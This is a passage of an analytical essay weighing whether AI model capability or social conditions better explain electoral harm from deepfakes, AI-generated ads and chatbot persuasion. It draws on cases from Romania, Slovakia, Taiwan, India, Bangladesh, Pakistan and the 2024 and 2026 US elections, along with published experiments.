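Georgescu received roughly two million votes, so $290,000 is about 14 cents per vote. American campaigns spend billions for small effects. Either the Romanian money was extraordinarily effective, or most of Georgescu's support came from free amplification and from people who already wanted a candidate like him. The rerun partly supports the second explanation, because Simion won almost 47 percent of the runoff vote without Peșchir's gifts. However, Simion was also popular online, and a two-candidate runoff attracts voters who preferred somebody else.

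The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its suspected failure to limit election interference. In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting evidence, though it credited TikTok with better detection and labeling of political accounts. A week later, a spokesperson called the company "extremely cooperative", according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). Manipulation continued before the rerun. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties in the five weeks before the May 2025 vote.

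Georgescu's trial will probably not settle how the online campaign affected voters. Prosecutors accuse him of complicity in a plot by a mercenary leader, Horațiu Potra, to overthrow the constitutional order after the annulment, which Georgescu denies. The High Court allowed the trial to begin in August 2026 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*).

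### The two elections compared

A convincing deepfake circulated before Slovakia's election, but it has not been shown to have affected the vote. Romania annulled an election after a campaign in which generative AI seems to have played a small part. If harm depended mainly on the quality of the tools, Slovakia would more likely have been the country with the greater harm. The comparison therefore counts against the capability view, but only modestly, because the effect in Slovakia has not been measured.

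The harms also differ in kind. A court annulled the Romanian election, and the severity of that decision does not measure how many votes the TikTok campaign moved. The judges acted on their own initiative, relying on intelligence documents. If they had let the runoff go ahead, the same campaign would have left Romania with a contested result, as the recording did in Slovakia, and possibly with Georgescu as president.

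Social conditions also do not fully explain the Romanian outcome, because TikTok's recommendation system and its failure to label Georgescu's posts were features of the platform, not the country. These factors fit Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that AI makes fakes easy to produce but does little to make them easier to distribute. Georgescu's promoters relied on coordination and money for distribution.

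### Whether low trust was a cause

Both explanations rely on distrust, whose effect is hard to isolate. *TikTok, Telegram, and Trust* (Radu, 2025) describes rising political instability and an economic downturn in Romania. Either could have turned voters against established parties whether or not they trusted the news, and both could also have lowered trust. A survey taken in one country at one time cannot separate these influences.

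Trust in government is also a flawed measure because it partly reflects whether people like the party in power. Public confidence in Slovakia rose after Fico took office, which critics interpret as growing support for his government. If they are right, the 18 percent figure from before the election partly reflects voters' desire for change, and using it to explain Fico's victory is close to circular. Trust in the courts or the electoral authority would be a better measure.

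Manipulation may also have produced the distrust. De Nadal and Jančárik blame low trust in Slovak institutions largely on domestic and foreign operations to undermine democracy, along with chaotic government. Florența describes a Russian effort, begun in 2019, to erode Romanians' trust in the democratic order. If they are right, earlier campaigns, mostly run without generative AI, helped to create the distrust, and a comparison that treats trust as separate from those campaigns will attribute some of their effect to social conditions.

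Finally, people chose these two elections for study because the results were shocking. Other countries with low trust have held elections without a crisis, and few people investigate why the fakes and influencer campaigns there failed. A fair test of whether social conditions predict harm would have to include those countries.

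## Taiwan, India and Bangladesh

Taiwan, India and Bangladesh all held national elections in the first half of 2024, when campaigners in each could use much the same AI tools. Nobody has shown that a fake decided any of the three results. Unlike Slovakia and Romania, they therefore provide cases in which people made fakes and the result stood. Bangladesh voted again in February 2026, after the tools had improved, which allows a comparison of the same country at two dates.

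*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of Taiwan and India, draws on 55 interviews with 72 people, totaling 64 hours. The team, led by a Microsoft researcher, worked in Taiwan from December 20, 2023 to January 19, 2024, around the vote on January 13. It interviewed people there who track and counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. It reached India on June 3, the day before the results came out, and also interviewed people who make political content, including consultants, influencers and founders of AI start-ups. In both places, the interviewees had expected AI to bring deceptive attacks on candidates, but they had seen few of these and many other uses.

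### Four ways to portray a politician

Daepp and colleagues classify AI portrayals of politicians by whether AI's role is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal is promotional or derogatory. Influencers who put Prime Minister Narendra Modi into a video of a dancing rapper made an obvious, promotional portrayal. Indian candidates who had their speeches dubbed into other languages were also promoting themselves, but listeners could mistake the results for ordinary recordings. A TikTok filter that turned Taiwanese users into an angry, scolding version of a presidential candidate was obvious and derogatory. Hidden, derogatory portrayals include speeches altered to add controversial statements. The team uses "deepfake" only for this last category, which is narrower than the usual sense.

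The team did not count how many portrayals of each kind circulated, so the claim that deceptive ones were rare is based on what the interviewees noticed. But it is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that half of the 78 cases they examined showed no intent to deceive.

Campaigners did not seem to lose much by making AI's role obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, deliberately made one image of a candidate look like a cartoon so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. He reasoned that people who already accept the story behind an image do not care whether the image is real. Simon and Altay make a similar argument about people who seek out false stories that suit them.

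### What held Indian campaigners back

Fear of the law was one restraint. An influencer told the team that an arrest had made him more careful about the facts in his posts, and several founders of AI start-ups said they had refused requests for legal reasons. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, paused his work after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry and Modi spoke out against deepfakes. He later signed a public pledge with other technologists and began to put a visible watermark on his videos. Labelling a fake also makes its creator harder to sue for defamation.

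Reputation was another. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page that led to a career in marketing, said that clients in his small industry would stop hiring him if they caught him doing something shady.

Social context limited the effect of fakes because people judge a new claim by what they already know. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, could tell that a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake, because a real endorsement would have made news around the world. Daepp and colleagues think this is why deceptive fakes clustered in periods when facts were unsettled, such as border skirmishes and the media blackouts before elections. The Slovak recording appeared during such a blackout.

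The strongest evidence that traceability matters concerns the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer clones made with its software after it introduced a fee of about a dollar a month. Daepp and colleagues attribute the drop to the payment details, which tied each user to a real identity and so made users afraid of being found. The voices were as good as before, so the change was in availability. But a fee also deters people who have no card or who only wanted to play with a free tool, and the fact-checkers' impression is not enough to show how much each reason contributed.

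The interviews probably make the restraints look stronger than they are. Recruiting through personal contacts mostly reaches people with a reputation to protect, and many interviewees agreed to be named, which gave them a reason to describe themselves as careful. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so nearly all the direct evidence about what restrains creators comes from India.

A reputation and a known address did not deter some prominent Indians either. During the 2024 state election in Maharashtra, Sambit Patra, a spokesman for Modi's party, the BJP, shared AI-generated voice clips in which an opposition politician seemed to discuss misusing funds, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Artificial Intelligence and the Escalation of Political Manipulation in South Asia*. People who share a fake run less risk than its maker, since they can say they believed it,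 and a spokesman for the governing party may have less to fear from the police than an influencer does.

### Foreign and anonymous operators

These restraints work only on people who can be identified and punished. A troll group in another country is safe from Indian or Taiwanese prosecutors if its own government does not want to pursue it. People who post anonymously do not put their careers at risk. Content farms, which build up audiences to sell advertising or the accounts themselves, can delete embarrassing posts before a sale. Operators with technical skill avoid the safeguards in commercial AI products by running open models on their own computers.

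India's caution at home did not extend to Bangladesh. The US-based Center for the Study of Organized Hate tracked more than 700,000 posts on X that alleged a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh between August 2024 and January 2026. It traced over 90 percent of them to India, TRT World reports. Most of the posts may have been made without AI, so the figure shows how much people will publish about another country, not how much AI helped them.

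Daepp and colleagues also doubt that distribution is as hard to buy as Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Indian campaigns hired influencers, paid content farms for posts and messaged voters directly on encrypted apps. Georgescu's promoters in Romania bought attention in similar ways, so the objection to Kapoor and Narayanan holds whether or not AI made the content.

### Different fears in Taiwan and India

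Interviewees in Taiwan and India worried about election integrity and polarization. Taiwanese interviewees also feared that a foreign state could use propaganda to weaken their people's ability to decide their own future, because China claims the island as its territory. Indian interviewees feared that posts would inflame religious and caste divisions and set off violence. The same video generator could be used for either purpose, and people expected different harms from it because of their geography and history.

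In Taiwan the main concern was distortion, which means promoting some stories and crowding out others without necessarily lying. Shortly before the election, a mistranslated government alert reported a missile when a satellite had flown overhead, and a flurry of posts varied by AI followed. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared such floods of posts to an attack that overwhelms a website with requests.

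The restraints do not fully address the Indian fear, because a fake can inflame hatred without deceiving anyone. Before local elections in Assam, the state's BJP unit published videos of an imagined future in which Muslims seize public land and turn landmarks into Islamic sites. Viewers could see that the scenes had not happened. Making a fake obvious protects its creator from a defamation suit but does little to protect the people it depicts.

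These are all reports of what people feared. Daepp and colleagues do not measure any loss of self-determination in Taiwan or trace any violence in India to an AI fake.

### Efficiency across languages and formats

The interviews support the capability view on one point. Daepp and colleagues conclude that AI helped propagandists mainly by making them more efficient, and they describe three gains.

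First, AI makes coordinated posting harder to spot. Indian operators still paid people to post, since labor was cheap, but used ChatGPT to vary the captions. An influencer explained that fact-checkers notice a campaign when its posts all use the same words. The team calls the varied version AIPasta, after "copypasta", the practice of pasting one text many times. In an experiment that the team cites, people were more likely to see a true consensus in AIPasta than in copied posts.

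AI also lets operators put a message in a different format. A consultant showed how he could make a video of a message that would once have been text or a still image. Video is harder to check because most platforms offer no way to search for a clip's source, and few of the fact-checkers were active on short-video apps.

The third gain is in languages. Shrivastav's local staff used ChatGPT to translate their reports into English, so he could run campaigns in parts of India whose languages he does not speak. In Taiwan, foreign operators had long given themselves away by making mistakes when converting mainland China's simplified characters into the traditional ones used on the island, and AI helps them avoid these mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, noticed accounts that argued fluently in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, in English about American politics.

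The Taiwanese example clearly fits Ferrara's description of a check that worked only because imitation used to be hard. It does not matter how careful local campaigners are if the operator is abroad. On this evidence, better tools should help foreign operators most, and the social restraints that limited deceptive fakes in India would do little to stop them.

The concession is limited because these gains come from fluent text and quick translation, not from realistic faces, which the team thinks propagandists could often match with cheap fakes. Lower costs are also not evidence that anybody changed their mind. Some of the Indian videos were tailored to viewers' caste and occupation, but in the experiment Simon and Altay cite, tailoring made AI-written text no more persuasive.

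### Bangladesh in 2024 and 2026

Bangladesh had weaker institutions than Taiwan or India. In January 2024 the Awami League, the party of Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, won an election that its main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted. A student-led uprising toppled Hasina that summer. An interim government then banned the Awami League's activities and held an election on February 12, 2026. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) calls it the country's first genuinely competitive election since 2008.

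Fact-checkers found little AI in Bangladesh's 2024 election, where cheap fakes outnumbered AI fakes by more than twenty to one. Rahman and Dip (2024) collected the work of four fact-checking organizations and found three deepfake videos among 157 false items. Two widely circulated fakes showed women running as independents, Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, announcing that they had withdrawn. Aman notes in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* that many commenters believed the videos. Nigar still won, by 66,149 votes to 43,491, according to the Daily Observer's *AL wins 3 seats, Ind 2 in Gaibandha* (2024). Begum lost, and nobody has established whether the fake caused her defeat.

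Rahman and Dip suggest that the boycott explains the lack of activity, since the result was predictable and few people had a reason to try to persuade voters. Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* instead attributes it to AI being less advanced and less accessible in early 2024 than it later became. By 2026 both the politics and the tools had changed, so either explanation would lead us to expect more fakes.

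Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* analyzed 528 false claims about the 2026 election that nine fact-checking organizations had debunked. About 12 percent involved AI, and nearly seven in ten of those, or about 44, were videos.

| | Rahman and Dip, 2024 election | Raso, 2026 election |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 54 days | 72 days |
| Fact-checking organizations | 4 | 9 |
| False items | 157 | 528 |
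| AI videos | 3 | about 44 |
| AI videos as a share of items | 1.9% | about 8% |
| AI videos per day | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Other false items per day | 2.9 | 6.7 |

The daily number of other false items a little more than doubled, as did the number of organizations looking for them, while AI videos rose about elevenfold. More fact-checkers and a real contest could each explain a general increase, but neither explains why AI's share grew so much. Better and cheaper tools are the most likely reason, although fact-checkers may also have become more alert to AI. The capability view therefore fits the number of fakes in Bangladesh well.

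AI did not drive the final surge of falsehoods. In the 48 hours before polls opened, when campaigning was illegal, fact-checkers debunked 95 false claims about the election. In those two days, 11 AI fakes appeared, about a tenth of all the political falsehoods and close to AI's share over the whole period.

Fact-checkers also missed most of the AI content, because much of it made no claim they could check. In *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam found over 800 uploads of AI-generated videos in the first half of January 2026 from 21 Facebook pages and their linked accounts. Many showed invented people, such as an old day laborer who promised to vote for the BNP and a policewoman who called its main rival, the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, immensely popular. Some viewers thanked the speakers in the comments. On Facebook,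 60 percent of the videos had no AI label.

### The harm in Bangladesh

Jamaat, the party that benefited most from AI-generated videos, lost Bangladesh's 2026 election. The EU Election Observation Mission identified 173 such videos with 23 million views. More than half of the videos promoted Jamaat, and a fifth promoted the BNP. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) reports a separate count of 72 AI cases, 47 of which targeted the BNP. The BNP won by a landslide. Jamaat might have done worse without the videos, but they did not outweigh the other influences on voters.

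The worst documented attack linked to online falsehoods came before the campaign, on December 18, 2025. Mobs set fire to the offices of two newspapers, Prothom Alo and The Daily Star, after the death of Sharif Osman Hadi, a young activist whom a gunman had shot six days earlier. The fire trapped 29 people in The Daily Star's building. The EU mission blames online disinformation and hate speech. The Daily Star and the fact-checking group Dismislab analyzed 3,064 Facebook posts from that week, and Prothom Alo published the results. The posts falsely called the newspapers Indian agents, and some explicitly told readers to burn named buildings. The analysis mentions no AI-made material.

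An AI-generated image did circulate that week, showing a student leader having tea with the man accused of shooting Hadi. Fact-checkers exposed it as fake, and no published evidence connects it to the arson.

The analysis does document institutional failure. Police monitored Facebook by browsing it much as any user would. Officers stood by during the attack, and a senior officer later said that intervening might have led to shooting. About 20 hours after the first attack, the telecoms regulator sent Meta an urgent letter complaining that the company had not responded in time to earlier requests. Calling for a newspaper to be burned requires no technology newer than a Facebook account, and the police and Meta were the ones who could have stopped the calls. These failures are the best evidence from Bangladesh for the view that social conditions predict harm better than model capability does.

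Most of the other violence came from rivalry between and within parties. *Electoral Violence in Bangladesh 2026* (2026), by the local human rights group Odhikar, records 15 deaths and 670 injuries between December 11 and January 31. The government reported five deaths between December 11 and election day. In reporting these figures, neither Odhikar nor the government claimed that AI played a part.

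The harm that observers attribute to AI fell on women and religious minorities. Activate Rights, a Bangladeshi nonprofit, found that people had used AI to make explicit images of female candidates, according to IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes*. The group also found invented members of minorities warning that they would be sent to India unless people voted for Jamaat. Women made up 4 percent of candidates but received a disproportionate share of online abuse. Nobody has estimated how many women the images drove out of politics or how many Hindus the threats frightened.

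Bangladesh had banned deceptive AI content from the campaign, yet the videos continued unhindered, according to Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*. One page that carried them had seven administrators, all in Bangladesh and so within reach of its courts. The EU mission found that the bodies responsible for enforcing the ban lacked the technical means. In India, Jadoun and his colleagues labeled their work because they expected consequences if they did not. The comparison suggests that a ban restrains people only when it is enforced.

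Three countries are too few to prove that social conditions predict harm better than model capability does. The Indian interviews date from June 2024 and the Bangladeshi videos from January 2026, so better tools could explain some of the difference. Taiwan, India and Bangladesh also differ in wealth, language, party system and relations with their neighbors, and any of these could explain a contrast that seems to come from the strength of their courts. Institutions also varied in strength within Bangladesh in 2026, where the police failed but the EU mission judged the election commission independent and trustworthy.

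### Imran Khan's cloned voice

In Pakistan, weak protection of political rights made AI useful to people whose rights were poorly protected. Imran Khan went to prison in August 2023 and could not campaign in the February 2024 general election. His party, which had long relied on social media to reach young voters, used AI to give a speech in his voice. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate treats this as a positive use that helped make the contest less uneven.

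The tool would have been much less useful to a party whose leader could hold a rally. Its value depended on the prison and the censorship, so capability and social conditions together reduced a harm in this case. A count of political deepfakes would still include the speech as an incident.

Repression can also help a government that uses the same tools. Before Bangladesh's 2024 election, pro-government outlets spread a fake video of an opposition leader wavering over support for Gaza, according to a press report quoted on Election Law Blog. In 2026, with Hasina now the leader in exile, fake videos showed her making statements she never made. Supporters who are used to hearing a leader only through recordings have few ways to tell an authorized clone from a forgery, and a jailed leader may be unable to deny a fake.

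## The United States in 2024 and 2026

An uprising toppled Bangladesh's government between its two elections, so better tools were only one of many changes there. The United States changed less between November 2024 and November 2026. The same two parties competed in both elections, and the public was similarly polarized, but AI video became cheaper and more realistic. If bad social conditions amplify the harm from better tools, that harm should have grown in the United States, which Humprecht and colleagues rated as highly vulnerable.

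The two elections still differ. Americans elected a president in 2024, but in the 2026 midterms they elected only members of Congress and many state officials, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. State laws on AI in campaigns also multiplied between the two elections.

### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary, voters heard a clone of Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned the recording. The Phillips campaign denied knowing about it. Paul Carpenter, a magician, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording and that the job took less than 20 minutes.

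The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed the number of a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party. The law against falsifying caller ID is older than generative AI, so Kramer would have faced the same fine if he had hired an impersonator. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle with the FCC. The state also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI.

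*'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the FCC banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days of the incident, and that 16 states passed laws on AI in elections. American institutions identified and punished the culprit, whereas Bangladesh's ban on deceptive AI content went largely unenforced. But nobody measured how many people stayed at home because of the calls. Biden, who was not on the ballot, still won through write-in votes, though he might have won by more without the calls.

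### Deepfakes and the election calendar

Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 deepfake images, videos and audio clips that circulated on social media between May and December 2024. Publication of deepfakes spiked before key election events, as did likes and comments on them.

The tools changed little over those eight months, so the political calendar explains the spikes better than any technical advance does. But people also post more ordinary political content before a big event, so researchers would have to compare deepfakes with other posts to show that deepfakes follow a different pattern. Likes and comments come from people who enjoyed a joke as well as from people who were deceived.

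### Spending on AI advertisements

The best measure for 2026 is spending on AI-made political advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American political advertising, began publishing counts of these advertisements that year. It found them by looking for disclosures of AI use, following news reports, and having its staff watch for deepfakes and other AI visuals. The advertising firm AdImpact supplied the spending estimates.

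The Wesleyan Media Project published the first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the next in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) give the figures from the October release.

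| Date in 2026 | AI advertisements | Spending | From Republican sponsors | Disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

By November 12, political campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026). Wesleyan found less than $50,000 of such spending for 2024.

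These sums measure what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, not how deceptive the advertisements were. Rogelberg notes that AI can replace stock footage of a handshake as well as imitate a candidate's face. Some of the advertisements did fabricate scenes with real people. One from the race for governor of Maine shows Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash.

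AI advertisements were also a small part of the campaign. The $19.7 million counted in May was about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on races for Congress and governor. In October, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported that the two sides had spent $463 million on Senate advertising in two weeks, more than three times the AI total for the whole campaign.

### Whether the 2024 figure is comparable

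Spending of $137 million is more than 2,700 times $50,000, but the ratio is unreliable. In May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project called its AI count "a new line of analysis" and said its coding had just started. If nobody watched the 2024 advertisements in the same way, the $50,000 figure would be too low.

Wesleyan's total for 2024 probably omits at least one advertisement. In July 2023 Never Back Down, a group that supported Ron DeSantis for president, used an AI imitation of Donald Trump's voice in a television advertisement in Iowa. Politico reported that the group was spending at least $1 million to air it, 20 times Wesleyan's total. The project may have left out the primaries or classified the advertisement differently.

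AI advertisements were also harder to find in 2024. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, searched the advertising archives of Meta and Google by hand because the companies did not make their AI labels searchable. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* reports 71 examples of AI in political communication. Counts for the United States that year range from 30 incidents (IPIE) to 231 deepfakes (Postiglione and colleagues).

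By 2026, more campaigns were legally required to disclose their use of AI. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that more than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026. Like South Korea's ban, these laws make AI content easier to find.

Wesleyan's count also changed during 2026, as its staff began to find advertisements that nobody had disclosed. This is one reason the share of advertisements with a disclaimer fell from 48 to 27 percent, though campaigns may also have become less open. Part of the growth from 33 to 220 therefore comes from researchers finding advertisements they would previously have missed. Some of the growth is real, since 20 of the 33 advertisements in the May count had first appeared after the beginning of April.

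None of these problems is large enough to reverse the trend. If Wesleyan had missed 99 percent of AI spending in 2024, the true figure would have been $5 million, and the October 2026 total would still be 27 times as large. The 2026 figures are also undercounts, as the project says in each release, because many uses of AI leave no visible trace.

### Why Republicans bought most of them

Both parties could buy the same tools, but Republican sponsors paid for 81 percent of the 220 advertisements and Democratic sponsors for 12 percent. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and how their voters will react. He thinks Republican voters tolerate AI better because their leaders have praised it.

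The consultants who make advertisements also differ by party. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20 percent of Republican consultants consider it ethical to make an entire advertisement with AI without telling the public, compared with 11 percent of Democratic consultants. If the sponsor discloses its use of AI, the figures are 68 and 56 percent.

On this evidence, party norms determined who used what AI capability had made possible. Ridout also pointed out that good AI video had existed for a couple of years before many campaigns used it, so the rise in use since 2024 reflects changing habits as well as better tools. According to a survey that Greenwood cites, the share of political professionals using AI tools weekly rose from 59 to 83 percent in one year.

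Labels discourage advertisers for a different reason. New York University researchers tested labels in 2024 and found that they hurt the candidates who had used AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). In a later experiment that FiftyPlusOne describes, researchers added AI disclaimers to both real and fake videos, and voters became significantly more distrustful of the labelled ones. A campaign that obeys a labelling law is therefore at a disadvantage against a rival that ignores it. Some states have no labelling law and others cover only deepfakes, so the low share of labelled advertisements does not prove that campaigns broke the law.

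### James Talarico's victory in Texas

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026. In one online advertisement from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, he seems to wear a dress and sing about transgender children to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that people viewed it millions of times. His opponent, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, released a video in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico replied that his opponents were lying and that he had tried to ban such deepfakes.

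Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads. The headline's conclusion that the ads didn't sway voters is plausible, but the election results cannot establish it.

Nobody knows how Texans would have voted without the advertisements, and Talarico might have won by more. Other factors also strongly influenced the race. Paxton had a history of legal trouble, including indictments for securities fraud, though no conviction. By early September, Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on advertising since the May runoff, against less than $3 million from groups supporting Paxton, according to Fortune (2026). Much more outside money then came in, and advertisers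 spent over $112 million on the race in the three weeks after Labor Day.

Comparing many candidates would not solve the problem. Campaigns attack opponents who might win, so the candidates with the most deepfakes will include many strong ones. An analyst who compared them with candidates with no deepfakes could conclude that deepfakes help their targets, even if each one reduced its target's vote.

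The money spent on AI advertisements also matters less than it seems to, because most sponsors would have spent the same budget on conventional attack advertisements without AI. The effect of AI is therefore the difference between an AI advertisement and the one it replaced. The field experiments that Simon and Altay cite found that conventional advertising has close to no average effect on general elections.

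Researchers could measure this difference directly by randomly choosing which areas of a state receive an AI advertisement and which receive an ordinary one with the same message, then comparing voters' opinions or votes. A survey experiment would be cheaper but would miss the effects of repetition and of rebuttals in the news. Without such tests, the evidence does not establish whether openly artificial political content changes election results, according to a New York University report summarized in EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). The report suggests that campaigns may find such content more useful for raising money and mobilizing supporters than for changing minds.

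Beyond the effect on votes, Ridout worries that candidates will spend their time rebutting fakes and that voters will stop believing anything. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that Americans are already losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. If he is right, AI tools and social conditions are reinforcing each other, but neither Ridout nor Persily measures this.

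### Whether realistic fakes deceive more people

Experiments provide the missing comparison because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger worked with industry partners to make convincing deepfakes, and ran two experiments with 5,750 Americans in 2020. In one, some participants scrolled through a news feed containing a deepfake video of the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others received the same false story as audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text deceived a similar share.

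This supports Simon and Altay's argument that simple fakes are already good enough. The deepfakes date from 2020 and newer ones look better, but even a perfect deepfake is only as convincing as real footage. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, measured the value of real footage by giving 7,609 Americans persuasive messages either as video or as a written transcript. Participants were more likely to believe that the events in a video had happened, but the video changed their attitudes only slightly more than the transcript did. Neither experiment covers frauds like the fake video meeting in Hong Kong.

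Viewers who know that a video is fake may still be influenced by it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky describe three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many people who believed it still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. The samples were small, with fewer than 300 people each, and participants knew nothing else about the person on screen, whereas Texans knew much more about Talarico. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on labels, and it means an obvious fake such as the *Sound of Music* parody could still have done damage.

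Some evidence also supports Ridout's fear that fakes make people doubt everything. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

### Whether larger models persuade better

Researchers can test the capability view more directly with text generators, because they can give the same task to weak and strong models. For *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models of different sizes write 720 messages about ten American political issues, and tested the messages on 25,982 Americans. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of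 their size or smaller. Most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the leading models already did almost perfectly, so even larger models would have little room to improve.

But a reader cannot argue with a single message, so Hackenburg's team ran a much larger study of conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. Conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model. Over a third of the effect remained a month later.

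Size helped here too, but models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by only about 1.6 points more. Other changes had larger effects. Extra training in persuasion increased the shift in opinion by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, which agrees with the earlier experiment on tailoring that Simon and Altay cite.

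The study supports the capability view in one respect, since technical choices clearly made AI more persuasive. It also shows that a model's size is a poor guide to the danger. With the extra training, a small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024, and safeguards at the largest companies would not stop someone using the small model. Filling the conversation with factual claims was the most effective approach, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

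### Smaller effects in the United States

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, reports chatbot experiments in three countries. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's presidential election that year.

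In the United States, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier presidential elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about ten points.

Americans probably had less left to learn, since Trump had dominated the news for almost a decade and few voters were undecided about him. Kapoor and Narayanan's suggestion that AI has less to add in polarized races would also predict a smaller effect in the United States. But the Canadian and Polish experiments took place months later, with better models available, so part of the difference may come from the models.

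Another experiment by the same team helps separate these explanations. In Massachusetts, a chatbot that discussed a 2024 ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs had large effects on residents' support for it. They voted on the measure the same day as the presidential election, but few people had settled views on the subject and the parties had not fought over it for years. This result fits Stockwell's warning that local contests carry a higher risk. If polarization makes voters harder for a chatbot to move, a single ranking of countries by vulnerability, like that of Humprecht and colleagues, cannot show it.

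### From the laboratory to the electorate

Participants in these experiments agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters do not do. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The paper also reports that people mostly ask chatbots factual questions, such as when the election is, and much less often ask whom to vote for.

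If all 8 percent had talked to a chatbot secretly promoting one candidate, and each had moved by the 3.9 points that Lin and colleagues measured, average opinion across all adults would have shifted by about 0.3 points, and by less as the effect faded. That could matter only in an extremely close race, and no evidence suggests that any major chatbot secretly promoted a candidate.

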